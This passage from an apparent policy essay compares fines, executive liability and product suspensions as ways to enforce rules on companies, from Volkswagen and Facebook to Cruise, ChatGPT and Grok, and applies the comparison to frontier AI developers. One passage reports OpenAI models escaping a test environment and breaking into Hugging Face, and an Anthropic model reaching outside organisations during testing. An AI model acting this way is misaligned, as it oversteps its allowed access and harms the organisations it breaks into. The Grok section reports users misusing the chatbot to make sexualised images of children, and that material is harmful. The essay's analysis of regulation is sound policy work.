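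Some later defendants did go to prison. Four executives of Synthes, a medical device company, got five to nine months in 2011 and 2012 over unauthorised trials of a bone cement. In 2015 a judge gave Jack and Peter DeCoster three months each after eggs from their company caused a large salmonella outbreak. Prosecutors accepted that the DeCosters hadn't known the eggs were contaminated, but the judge found that they had ignored unsafe conditions.

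The UK's Senior Managers Regime is meant to establish in advance who is responsible. It began with banks in March 2016 and now covers most financial firms. Regulators must approve each senior manager, and a written statement lists what that person is responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, regulators can fine or ban the manager for failing to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that job. The government originally planned to make managers prove they had acted reasonably. It dropped that idea before the regime began, so regulators must prove that the manager did not.

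Regulators have brought few cases, and fewer still over poor oversight. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify a whistleblower, but he kept his job. In 2025 a tribunal upheld a ban on Staley and a fine of £1.1 million for misleading the regulator about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein. In 2023 regulators fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 over a computer migration that had locked customers out of their accounts five years earlier. TSB itself had already paid £48.65 million in fines.

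The regime may do more by making firms record each manager's responsibilities than by punishing managers. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators that run the regime, about 95% of firms surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour. That is weak evidence, since firms have reason to please their regulator and the survey did not measure misconduct. But a written list of responsibilities would have been valuable to the court in Braunschweig, which spent years working out who had been responsible for what.

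Prosecutors can also charge a manager with hiding a problem rather than causing it. In November 2016 hackers told Uber, the ride-hailing company, that they had taken data on 57 million passengers and drivers. Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, had testified ten days earlier to the Federal Trade Commission, which was investigating a previous breach. Sullivan arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. Uber's new chief executive disclosed the breach a year later.

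In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the commission's investigation and concealing a felony. Prosecutors had to prove that he knew about the crime and took active steps to hide it, which is harder than proving he had authority over security. They asked for 15 months in prison, but he got three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025. The judge who sentenced Sullivan said Travis Kalanick, Uber's chief executive in 2016, was just as culpable, but prosecutors never charged him.

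### How well personal liability deters

A company can recover from a fine more easily than a person can from prison. In late 2017, as Schmidt awaited sentencing, Volkswagen's chief executive predicted record deliveries for the year. Shareholders had paid for the scandal, including some who bought their shares after the cheating began. Personal liability instead punishes someone who could have prevented the violation.

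Deterring a manager also takes a much smaller threat than deterring the company. Suppose that releasing a product on time earns the company $500 million and the manager a $2 million bonus, and that the chance of punishment is 10%. A fine would have to reach $5 billion to deter the company, but a prison sentence would deter the manager if he would pay $20 million to avoid it, as many well-paid people would. The state loses little by imprisoning a manager, because the company can replace him and keep serving its customers, so the threat is more credible than a ruinous fine. The threat of prison works less well against a founder whose shares would gain billions from the same decision.

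Financial penalties on individuals are weaker than prison or a ban from the industry, because an insurer or employer may pay them. Volkswagen recovered about €288 million in 2021 over its directors' failures of oversight. Insurers agreed to pay €270 million of it, while Winterkorn paid €11.2 million and Stadler €4.1 million. In the United States, companies can often reimburse an officer who acted in good faith. The UK's financial regulators forbid insurance against their fines, and any law that relies on personal fines needs a similar rule.

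The Volkswagen cases at least partly support the complaint that blame falls on juniors. Liang and Schmidt went to prison, while Stadler and Neusser got suspended sentences. A rule that punishes people for what they knew tends to have this effect, because the people who build or test a product know most about it. Senior managers receive summaries, and can usually say that somebody left out the important part. The Park doctrine instead punishes people who had the authority to prevent the violation, but it can also convict an executive who was merely unlucky with a subordinate.

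The more serious objection is that managers will avoid learning bad news. Suppose a product has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and only an extra test would reveal the danger. A manager who orders the test and gets a bad result must delay the product and lose a $1 million bonus, so ordering the test costs the manager $100,000 on average. If the law punishes only managers who knew of the danger, a selfish manager will skip the test because skipping it costs nothing.

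Suppose the law also punishes managers who should have found out. If a manager who sells a dangerous product has a 20% chance of conviction and would pay $10 million to avoid conviction, then skipping the test on a product with a 10% chance of being dangerous has an expected cost of 10% × 20% × $10 million, or $200,000, so the manager orders the test. The objection is therefore strong against laws that punish only managers who knew of the danger, and much weaker against the Park doctrine and the Senior Managers Regime. Even those can discourage people from writing about dangers, since prosecutors can use what they write as evidence.

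### Decisions about training and releasing AI models

California legislators once came close to making AI executives personally liable. SB 1047, which preceded SB 53, originally required a senior officer of each developer to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. Legislators removed the threat of perjury in August 2024, and the governor vetoed the bill the following month. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) proposes holding developers liable through corporate governance offences and, for public harm and systemic risks, through strict liability offences, which require no proof of intent. Krook worries that when an AI agent commits a crime, too many people and systems may have contributed for anyone to be clearly responsible.

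That problem is less serious when a company releases a model, because somebody there approves the release on a known date, usually after seeing test results. A law could require each developer to name that person, as the UK requires banks to do, and to record which of the tests promised in its safety framework were complete. The same rule could cover the decision to start using a model internally. An executive who approved a release with tests missing could not easily blame an engineer.

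It is harder to blame individual managers for what happens in training, because a dangerous ability may emerge from hundreds of choices about data and computing power, and nobody may know about it until training has finished. It would be unfair to imprison an executive for failing to predict it. The executive could still be responsible for starting a large training run without the security the company had promised, or for continuing after a test crossed one of the company's warning thresholds.

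*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* objects more broadly that regimes like the UK's assume managers can foresee and control the risks of their business, and that AI that acts on its own weakens both assumptions. This is a good reason not to punish executives for everything a model does, but it doesn't justify excusing a skipped test, because a manager who can't predict a model's behaviour needs the test results even more.

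Basing liability on who knew about a danger would be particularly harmful in an AI company. Safety researchers know the most about a model's dangers, but usually have no power to stop its release. If they feared prosecution, they might investigate less or put less in writing, and the company's executives would learn less. The law should therefore hold responsible the people with authority to approve a release, and protect researchers who report a problem to any of them or to the state.

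Executives facing prison would have even more reason than their companies to keep safety frameworks vague. Personal liability would therefore work better if the law specified some minimum tests, or if an outside body had to approve the framework.

Concealment is probably the easiest conduct to punish first, because it is easier to prove that an executive lied about a test than that the test was inadequate. Existing law leaves a gap, since the obstruction statute used against Sullivan protects federal proceedings, while developers send their SB 53 incident reports to California. Requiring executives to sign a statement before each release, with prison for knowingly lying in it, would give state prosecutors a simple case. The law would also need to require them to make reasonable checks, or they could avoid learning about problems and then sign honestly.

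The Volkswagen cases also suggest that criminal trials would be far too slow to control a particular model. Even Schmidt, who was in custody and pleaded guilty, was not sentenced until eleven months after his arrest, and a contested case could take a decade. Lawmakers could borrow from the UK's system of approvals and let an AI regulator suspend an executive's authority to approve releases while it investigates. The suspension could take effect within days, and the company's existing products could stay on sale.

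## Facebook, Google and X: fines on dominant technology firms

In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) imposed several punishments at once on Facebook (now Meta). Facebook paid a record privacy penalty, accepted an outside assessor, and agreed that its chief executive would personally certify its compliance. Four years later the FTC accused the company of breaking the new terms.

### Facebook's two privacy orders

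The FTC first accused Facebook in 2011 of telling users they could keep information private and then sharing it. The agency generally can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, so it settled the case with a 20-year order, which became final in 2012. The order barred Facebook from misrepresenting how it protected and shared personal information, and required it to run a reasonable privacy programme, according to Help Net Security's *FTC wants Facebook to boost accountability and transparency, imposes $5 billion penalty*.

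An accounting firm had to assess that programme every two years. In 2015 Facebook learned that a researcher had passed its users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. In its report for the two years to February 2017, the firm still found the privacy controls effective. The public learned the scale of the leak in March 2018 from a whistleblower and newspapers. The leak affected up to 87 million people, most of whom had never used the app that collected the data but had a friend who had.

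After a 16-month investigation, the FTC announced on 24 July 2019 that Facebook would pay $5 billion for violating the 2012 order (FTC, 2019). This was nearly 20 times the largest previous penalty for a privacy or data security violation (Hunton, 2019).

The penalty was about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue, or roughly one month's worth. It was 3% of the company's revenue from 2012 to 2018, not much more than the 2.2% that drug companies paid over kickbacks. Facebook's shares rose 1.8% the day news of the settlement leaked, adding about $10 billion to the company's value, twice the fine. Facebook had already warned investors to expect a penalty of $3 billion to $5 billion, so the rise mostly reflects their relief that nothing worse was coming.

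In theory the fine could have been far larger. The maximum was about $42,500 per violation, and the leaked data covered about 70 million Americans. Counting each person as one violation gives a maximum fine of roughly $3 trillion.

The settlement also changed how Facebook was run. An independent committee of the board began overseeing privacy, and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had to certify compliance. He could face civil and criminal penalties for a false certification, according to WSJ's *Facebook Agrees to Pay $5 Billion in FTC Settlement* (2019). Facebook had to review the privacy risks of each new product, and the government would supervise it for another 20 years.

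Two of the five commissioners voted against the deal. Rohit Chopra argued that it did not change the advertising business that gave Facebook its reason to collect the data, and that it gave executives broad immunity. Rebecca Slaughter would have taken both the company and Zuckerberg to court. Consumer Reports (2019) also thought the measures were too weak to make a real difference. The majority replied that a court would probably have given the agency less. They may well have been right about the fine, but by settling they gave up the chance to question Zuckerberg under oath in public.

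In May 2023 the FTC claimed that Meta had not fully complied with the new order and had misled parents about whom their children could talk to on its Messenger Kids app. It proposed to stop Meta from profiting from the data of users under 18, and to forbid new products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme complied, but this time it did not seek a fine. The ban on new products resembles the growth cap on Wells Fargo, and would probably have worried Meta more than another $5 billion fine.

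Meta denied the claims and challenged the FTC's constitutional power to decide the case. A judge refused to halt the proceeding in March 2024, but two years after making the accusation the FTC had still not issued a final order. It also had not accused Zuckerberg of signing a false certification, and having to sign one deters an executive only if someone is prepared to check whether it was honest.

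Shareholders sued Zuckerberg and other current and former directors and officers in Delaware for more than $8 billion, to recover the fine and other costs for the company. They alleged that the directors had let Facebook violate the 2012 order and had then overpaid the FTC to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability. The defendants denied wrongdoing and settled in July 2025, on the second day of the trial, before Zuckerberg had testified. The settlement, disclosed that November, was $190 million, less than 4% of the fine. Insurers commonly pay such settlements, so the directors may have paid little of it themselves.

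### What the European fines changed

The European Commission has fined American technology firms more often than US authorities have. In July 2026 it fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which restricts how the largest platforms treat rivals and business customers. The Straits Times' *Google hit with $1.3 billion EU fine* (2026) puts Google's total EU fines at €10.38 billion over nearly two decades, which evidently excludes a €1.49 billion fine that a court annulled.

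The table covers Google's four competition fines, recent fines under the DMA and the Digital Services Act, and, in the last row, the largest privacy fine. The third column shows the time from the opening of the formal case to the fine.

| Case and year of fine | Fine | Years | In court | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, shopping results (2017) | €2.42 billion | 6.6 | Upheld in 2024 | Let rival shopping services bid for advertising space |
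| Google, Android (2018) | €4.34 billion | 3.3 | Cut to €4.125 billion in 2022, then upheld in July 2026 | Licensed its apps separately and let users choose a search engine |
| Google, search advertising contracts (2019) | €1.49 billion | 2.7 | Annulled in 2024 | Had dropped the disputed terms in 2016 |
| Google, advertising technology (2025) | €2.95 billion | 4.2 | Appealed | Offered changes but refused to sell part of the business |
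| Apple, app store (2025) | €500 million | 1.1 | Appealed | Changed its terms and fees for developers |
| Meta, personalised advertising (2025) | €200 million | 1.1 | Appealed | Offered users a version with less personalised advertising |
| X, verification badges and transparency (2025) | €120 million | 2.0 | Appealed | Unclear |
| Google, search and app store (2026) | €890 million | 2.3 | Google said it might appeal | Testing changes |
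| Meta, data transfers to the US (2023) | €1.2 billion | 2.8 | Appealed | Continued the transfers under a new EU-US agreement |

The Commission's fines are slow but hard to escape. A company that appeals must either pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee. Google provided a guarantee for its 2017 fine and paid in 2024, with interest, after losing its final appeal. The Android case took more than eleven years from opening to final judgment, but the courts cut the fine by only 5%. Xinhua's *EU fines Google 890 mln euros over search bias, Play Store restrictions* (2026) reports that Google lost its final Android appeal three weeks before its latest fine.

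It is more doubtful whether the fines changed Google's behaviour. In 2017 the Commission fined Google for favouring its own shopping service in search results, and in 2026 it fined the company under the DMA for favouring its own shopping, hotel, transport and sports services. The DMA is stricter than the competition law behind the 2017 fine, so the second violation is not quite a repeat offence. But it suggests that Google did not take the first fine as a warning against promoting its own services in search results.

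Orders with a deadline seem to work better. Under the DMA, the Commission can add a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover if a company does not comply. Alphabet, Google's parent, took in about $400 billion in 2025, so its maximum penalty is about $55 million a day. Within three weeks, the penalties could exceed the July fine. Apple announced its new terms for developers on the last day of its 60-day deadline. Google was already testing changes when the Commission fined it, and its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, complained that it had to remove search features that Europeans love. Walker speaks for an interested party, but Google probably would not complain about changes that did not hurt its business.

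Meta's €1.2 billion fine changed its conduct much less. The decision came almost ten years after the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems first complained, and it ordered Meta to stop sending Europeans' data to the United States. Before the deadline, the EU and the US agreed new rules that made the transfers lawful.

### Ireland and its largest companies

Ireland's Data Protection Commission imposed that fine, but it had not wanted to. Under EU privacy law, the regulator in the country where a company has its European headquarters leads the case, and Google, Apple and Meta all have theirs in Ireland. Regulators elsewhere can object to the lead regulator's draft decision, and a board of all the national regulators settles the dispute.

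Critics, including Schrems, say that the Irish regulator has been slow and lenient towards companies that employ thousands of people in the country and pay much of its corporation tax. The regulator's draft decisions support the charge of leniency. It proposed fining WhatsApp, which Meta owns, between €30 million and €50 million, and raised this to €225 million in 2021 after the board intervened. In the data transfer case it proposed no fine. The Irish government also appears to have had an interest in favouring large technology companies. In a separate tax case, it spent years in court arguing that Apple did not owe it €13 billion, and lost in 2024.

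The regulator replies that it has imposed more in fines than any other privacy authority in Europe. It also argues that it must follow procedure carefully because these companies challenge almost everything in court, and that disagreements between regulators are a normal part of the system. The point about procedure is fair, as Google's annulled fine shows. The total is a weaker defence because other regulators forced it to increase several of the largest fines.

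Ireland had also collected only about €20 million of more than €4 billion in fines by early 2026, according to Irish press reports. Most of the rest was held up in the courts, because under Irish law the regulator cannot collect a fine until a court confirms it. A company that appeals can therefore delay payment for years without interest, even if it loses.

The AI Act avoids much of this problem. Christoph points out that the Commission itself fines AI model providers, so enforcement doesn't depend on 27 national authorities. A developer can't get a more lenient regulator by choosing where to put its office. But the Commission has its own reasons to hesitate, and since 2025 the main one has been the US government.

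### Trade threats over the fines

In a February 2025 memorandum, President Trump threatened tariffs in response to foreign fines and taxes on American technology companies. After the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion that September, he threatened a trade investigation. When the Commission fined X in December, the US trade representative named European companies, including SAP and Spotify, that could face restrictions in return. The State Department then barred entry to four campaigners and Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner and an architect of the law behind the X fine.

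The visa ban did Europe almost no economic harm, but it personally punished an official for a law he had helped create and enforce. Managers who break rules are rarely punished as quickly.

By 21 July 2026, members of Congress wanted an investigation under Section 301, a law that allows tariffs against unfair foreign trade practices (Stanciuc (2026), in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). The Commission fined Google two days later. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said that the Commission's fines on Google exceeded 2% of the EU budget and threatened stable trade relations (冯 (2026), in *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*). The next day Trump announced an investigation, promised "a substantial TARIFF", and predicted that the EU would reverse the penalties entirely (Superville and Binkley (2026), in *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*).

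In November the US proposed new tariffs on 14 economies, including the EU (Euronews, *US proposes new tariffs on 14 major trading partners, the EU included*, 2026). USTR (2026) gave excess manufacturing capacity, not fines, as the legal basis. Anger over the fines may have made the US less willing to spare Europe, but that is hard to prove.

These threats can greatly increase the cost of punishing in the game described at the start. The EU exported goods worth about €530 billion to the United States in 2024. One extra percentage point of tariff on those goods would raise about €5 billion a year, six times Google's July fine. American importers would pay part of it, but European carmakers and winegrowers would lose sales over a dispute they had no part in.

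There is some evidence that the threats worked. According to press reports, the Commission postponed Google's fine in September 2025 after its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, objected. It still issued the fine within days. Reuters reported in March 2025 that the fines on Apple and Meta would be modest, partly to avoid provoking Trump. The July 2026 decision against Google took 28 months, while the DMA's target is 12. Google was negotiating over changes to its services for much of that time, so politics may not explain the whole delay.

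EU competition law and the Digital Markets Act both allow fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. By a rough calculation from the companies' annual revenue, the 2017 and 2018 fines on Google were about 30% and 44% of that maximum, and its September 2025 fine was about 9%. Apple's fine, Meta's fine and each of the two parts of Google's July 2026 fine were between 1.2% and 1.4% of the maximum.

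The fines may be small partly because the Commission takes into account how long a violation lasted, and the DMA's obligations have applied only since March 2024. But by the time Google was fined, its violation had lasted twice as long as Apple's, and the percentage was nearly the same. The Commission seems to have decided to keep fining American companies but to keep the fines small. The threats have not stopped enforcement, but they have probably reduced what companies pay for breaking the rules.

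### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

These companies all have European offices, bank accounts and customers, but Clearview AI, a New York company, does not. It copied billions of photographs of faces from the internet without asking anyone, and sells police forces a tool for identifying people from them. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not complied with the French order. The Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview has not paid these fines, which total about €96 million.

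Clearview argues that European privacy law does not apply to it because it has no office or customers in the EU. American courts generally refuse to enforce another country's penalties, so European regulators cannot easily collect fines through them. The Dutch regulator warned Dutch organisations not to use Clearview and said it would examine whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable. This may be a more effective threat than a fine on the company, because directors have to travel and may enter countries where the liability can be enforced.

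Clearview did respond to American law. In 2022 it settled a case in Illinois by agreeing not to sell its database to most private companies nationwide. It could not afford to compensate the plaintiffs in a separate class action, so in 2025 a judge approved a settlement that gave them a 23% stake, then worth about $52 million. Clearview was close to judgment-proof in the United States too, but an American court could at least reach its shares.

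The Commission could collect fines much more easily from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which have European subsidiaries and large European sales, than from a foreign developer that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download and has no business in Europe. The AI Act requires foreign providers to appoint a representative in the EU, but appointing one does not put the developer's assets within the Commission's reach. Even an order to withdraw the model would achieve little once thousands of people had copied it.

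### The AI Act's first cases

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information to model providers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 providers received one, according to a Spanish blog post, TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could make it less dependent on what developers choose to report.

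In the summer, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). On 11 September Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told developers to "get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

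In a second round of requests, the Commission asked the companies how many such incidents had happened, how many had affected the EU, and how they had changed their risk assessments. The last replies arrived on 24 November, according to *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* (黃, 2026). The Commission has not published the number of incidents.

By 6 December 2026, the European Commission had not opened a formal proceeding against any AI model provider under the AI Act. Bloomberg reported that it was preparing to open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, but a spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

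Such a case would turn partly on whether the Act's exemption for research and testing applies. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, thinks it clearly covers both incidents. An unnamed Commission official argued that the Act applies once a model escapes its test and affects the European market, and that Hugging Face has European customers. The official's reading makes more practical sense, since a model that breaks into somebody else's computers is no longer only an experiment. But the argument is risky for a first case, because if the Commission lost, developers would learn that some of their most dangerous work was beyond its reach.

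If the Commission won, the fine might be small. A fine of 1.3% of OpenAI's likely maximum for a decision in 2027, in line with the recent DMA cases, would be $12 million to $16 million, or about 3.4 hours of the company's 2026 revenue. A fine of 44% of the maximum, the share Google faced over Android, would be roughly $400 million to $530 million, enough to cancel most or all of the $500 million gain in the earlier examples if punishment were certain. The Commission's recent fines point towards the lower end of this range, but the lower figure is not a forecast, because the Commission could reasonably treat an escaped AI agent as more serious than unfair app-store terms.

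A fine would also take time. If the Commission opened a case in January 2027, it would decide in early 2028 at the pace of its Apple case, or in early 2029 at the pace of its X case. It is unlikely to run out of time, though. Draft rules would give it five years to impose a fine and let investigative steps restart that period, up to a limit of ten years, according to Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*.

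The Commission therefore seems ready to investigate an American developer, and probably to fine one, but not heavily while the US government is threatening tariffs. A negotiated outcome is more likely. Christoph describes a procedure in which a developer offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission makes them binding and takes no further action. This would suit both sides because the developer would avoid a finding that it broke the law, and the US government would have no fine to retaliate against.

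Specific commitments could still do some good. For example, a developer could promise to run dangerous tests only on computers with no internet connection and to let an outsider check. Such commitments would be harder to enforce than the order against Apple, however, because the AI Act's penalty clause for model providers has no daily penalty. A developer that broke its commitments would face another investigation and, perhaps years later, another fine.

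## Cruise, ChatGPT and Grok: taking away permission to operate

Regulators seldom punish an AI company by stopping its product. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,060 reported incidents of harm from AI. Only 4% led to the end of a product or feature, while in 51% the company responsible made a statement. The 4% is approximate because a language model sorted the incidents, and its labels for actions were only 87% accurate. But three cases show that a suspension can change a company's conduct within weeks, which the European fines rarely did.

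### The suspension of Cruise

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the night of 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which also hit her and then stopped. According to Cruise, the taxi's software mistook the collision for a side impact, so the taxi pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging and seriously injuring her.

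The next morning Cruise's staff briefed California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had issued the company's permits, and did not mention the dragging. According to Smart Cities Dive, the DMV says the video Cruise showed it also left out the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that staff had tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection and had relied on it instead of describing the dragging themselves. By the firm's count, more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. The DMV found out from another government agency, so it detected the omission partly by luck.

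On 24 October, 22 days after the collision, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) said the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. The suspension took effect at once and had no end date. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver, but would get the suspended permits back only when it met the DMV's requirements "to the department's satisfaction". The state's utilities commission also withdrew permission to carry paying passengers, which it had granted only three months earlier (The Washington Times, 2023). Within days Cruise grounded its driverless cars everywhere, including in states where California's regulators had no power (Hull and Welch, *GM’s Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*, 2023).

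Delay usually helps the company, but during a suspension the company loses business every day until it satisfies the regulator. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November. In December the company dismissed nine other leaders and laid off about a quarter of its staff.

The fines came later and were tiny. Cruise paid the utilities commission $112,500 in June 2024 and the federal road-safety regulator $1.5 million that September. In November it admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation, and paid $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement. These payments totalled about $2.1 million, equal to about six hours of GM's losses on Cruise in the third quarter of 2023, when it lost $732 million. Cruise reportedly paid the injured woman $8 million to $12 million, several times as much as it paid the authorities.

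In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service, after spending more than $10 billion on the company. It blamed the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition. Those were real problems. GM had already lost $1.9 billion on Cruise in the first nine months of 2023, and Ford had closed its own robotaxi unit in 2022 because profits were too far off to justify the cost (Los Angeles Times (2023)). GM also kept funding Cruise for almost 14 months after the suspension, so the suspension alone didn't end the business.

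On the other hand, Waymo, a competitor owned by Alphabet, kept the permits the same regulators had given it and expanded while Cruise was off the road. The suspension probably made Cruise lose its competitive position and made GM less patient with it. Nobody can say exactly how much value that destroyed, but even if it was only $1 billion, a tenth of what GM had spent, that is more than 470 times the fines.

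### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had never issued ChatGPT a permit, but it was still able to stop the service in Italy. EU privacy law lets a national authority temporarily ban a company from processing personal data. The Garante used this power in an emergency order on 30 March 2023, ten days after a data breach let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. It said OpenAI lacked a legal basis for training on personal data, told people too little about it, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI could not run ChatGPT in Italy without processing Italians' data, so it blocked Italian users the next day.

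ChatGPT returned to Italy after four weeks, on 28 April. By then OpenAI had explained more clearly what data it used for training, given Europeans a form for objecting to that use, and begun asking Italian users to confirm their age. Neither OpenAI nor Clearview AI had an office in the EU at the time. Clearview ignored its European fines, but OpenAI made these changes because it had Italian customers and wanted more.

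OpenAI had less reason to cooperate once ChatGPT was back. The Garante later accused it of failing to introduce proper age verification or run an information campaign the authority had ordered, according to the law firm ADVANT Nctm. In November 2024, 19 months after its emergency order, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million over these and its original complaints. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period concerned.

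A Rome court suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The judge considered only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal. According to PPC Land, the court held that Italy had no right to judge the company, but it did not clear OpenAI of breaking the law. OpenAI had opened an Irish office in February 2024, which made Ireland's regulator the lead authority for the company.

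The emergency order therefore achieved more in four weeks than the fine did in three years. But it also raises a concern about fair procedure, because OpenAI changed its service before any court had examined the Garante's complaints, and might have done so even if most of them had been wrong. Companies therefore need a quick way to appeal when a regulator suspends their service.

### The Grok image scandal

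Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, makes the chatbot Grok, which is built into the social network X. In December 2025, xAI gave all users tools for generating and editing images, according to a lawsuit described by Rankin (2026) in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*. People were soon using Grok to undress women and children in photographs. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

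Around 9 January 2026 the company limited the image tools on X to paying subscribers. On 14 January it said Grok would no longer let any X user edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. It also promised to stop people from generating such images where they are illegal, according to The Star's *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026). The table shows what the authorities did.

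| Authority | Action in 2026 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Blocked Grok on 10 January | Restored access on 1 February |
| Malaysia | Blocked Grok on 11 January | Restored access in late January |
| Philippines | Blocked Grok on 16 January | Restored access on 21 January |
| California's Attorney General | Demanded on 16 January that xAI stop, and report its steps within five days | Was still investigating in mid-February |
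| Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator | Opened an investigation of X in January | X tightened its age checks; no decision by mid-October |
| European Commission | Opened an investigation of X in January | No decision by early December |
| Amsterdam District Court | Ordered xAI and X in March to stop the undressing of Dutch residents | €100,000 a day for disobedience, up to €10 million |
| Virginia and Oregon | Sued in November | Cases pending |

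The blocks added pressure when the scandal was already hurting the company, so they may not explain the change of 14 January on their own. The company had made its first restriction before any country blocked Grok, and California and the UK had begun investigating by the 14th.

The changes were also incomplete. Virginia alleges that people could still make such images through Grok's separate app and website. Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Philippine officials said after five days that they had checked the safeguards and were satisfied (ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026)). Five days is very little time to test a model that millions of people are trying to trick. A quick suspension works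 best for a fault that the regulator can check quickly, and many dangers of frontier models take longer to check.

The slower investigations have produced much less. X had sent the European Commission three annual reports on the risks of its service, but Vergnolle found that none mentioned Grok. Any law that lets a company describe its own risks has this weakness, including the American laws on safety frameworks. On a side issue, Ofcom did get X to block pornography more consistently for users who had not proved their age.

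Ofcom's difficulty is partly legal. Griffiths (2026), who runs its online safety work, told a parliamentary committee in October that the regulator must go to court to block a service, and can apply only while the service is still breaking the rules. An interim order requires almost as much evidence as a final one. Ofcom also can't seek a block merely because a company hasn't paid a fine. It had issued 31 fines under the Online Safety Act, worth more than £7 million, and collected £135,000, or less than 2%. Most of those fines were against small foreign companies, and X would be easier to collect from. Griffiths suggested that Parliament consider letting Ofcom order urgent action itself, which would bring its powers closer to the DMV's.

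The Dutch order came from a lawsuit by Offlimits, a group that combats online sexual abuse and had concluded that regulators were moving too slowly (Jahangir, 2026, *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*). The daily penalty would reach its €10 million cap after 100 days, which Musk's companies could easily afford. The ban on X offering Grok while in breach is a stronger threat.

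xAI told the court that it could not prevent all abuse and should not pay for what malicious users did, according to Cyprus Mail (2026). That would be a fair defence for a company whose safeguards occasionally failed. It is less convincing from one that advertised a "spicy mode".

### Why these threats worked

The DMV, the Garante and the Indonesian government could all stop a product in days, without first proving their case in court. They also risked little by doing so, because San Franciscans could still take a Waymo or an ordinary taxi, and Malaysians who lost Grok could use another chatbot.

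Italy's order harmed the public somewhat more. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries, and found that the Italians' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. More Italians also began using tools that disguise a user's location. Some people therefore get around a block, and more would do so if they depended on the product.

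Another advantage of a suspension over a fine is that it can prevent further harm. In the two-step game described at the start, the harm had already happened, so the state could gain from punishing a company only by deterring future violations. But the DMV believed that Cruise's cars were still dangerous, so it had a good reason to stop them even if no other company was watching, and Cruise could not expect it to relent once press coverage died down.

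### Frontier models that customers rely on

A suspension would hurt a frontier AI developer far more than the penalties in the American laws. If OpenAI takes in $50 billion a year, stopping all its sales would cost it about $137 million a day. In fifteen days it would lose about as much as the $2 billion fine in the earlier example. These figures somewhat overstate the loss, because the company would spend less on computing and might win back customers later.

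But the public would also suffer far more from losing these models than it did from losing Cruise. Companies now build products on them, and governments use them. Customers could move to a competitor only if it had enough spare chips to serve them. OpenAI would probably not believe a regulator that threatened to stop all its models for 15 days.

The state could more credibly threaten to stop only the newest model, and the threat would be strongest just after release. In the same game, the respect for the law that the state gains by punishing a developer is worth $200 million, so it will act only if the disruption costs less than that. Suppose the disruption would cost nothing on the day a model is released, and $50 million more with each month that customers build on it. The threat is then credible for four months. These numbers are invented, but the cost of disruption surely does rise as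 customers build on a model, so a regulator that moves slowly will become less willing to act.

Customers could meanwhile go back to the previous model, much as Cruise could still test cars with a driver. A growth cap similarly restricts a company without shutting it down.

### Internal models and downloadable weights

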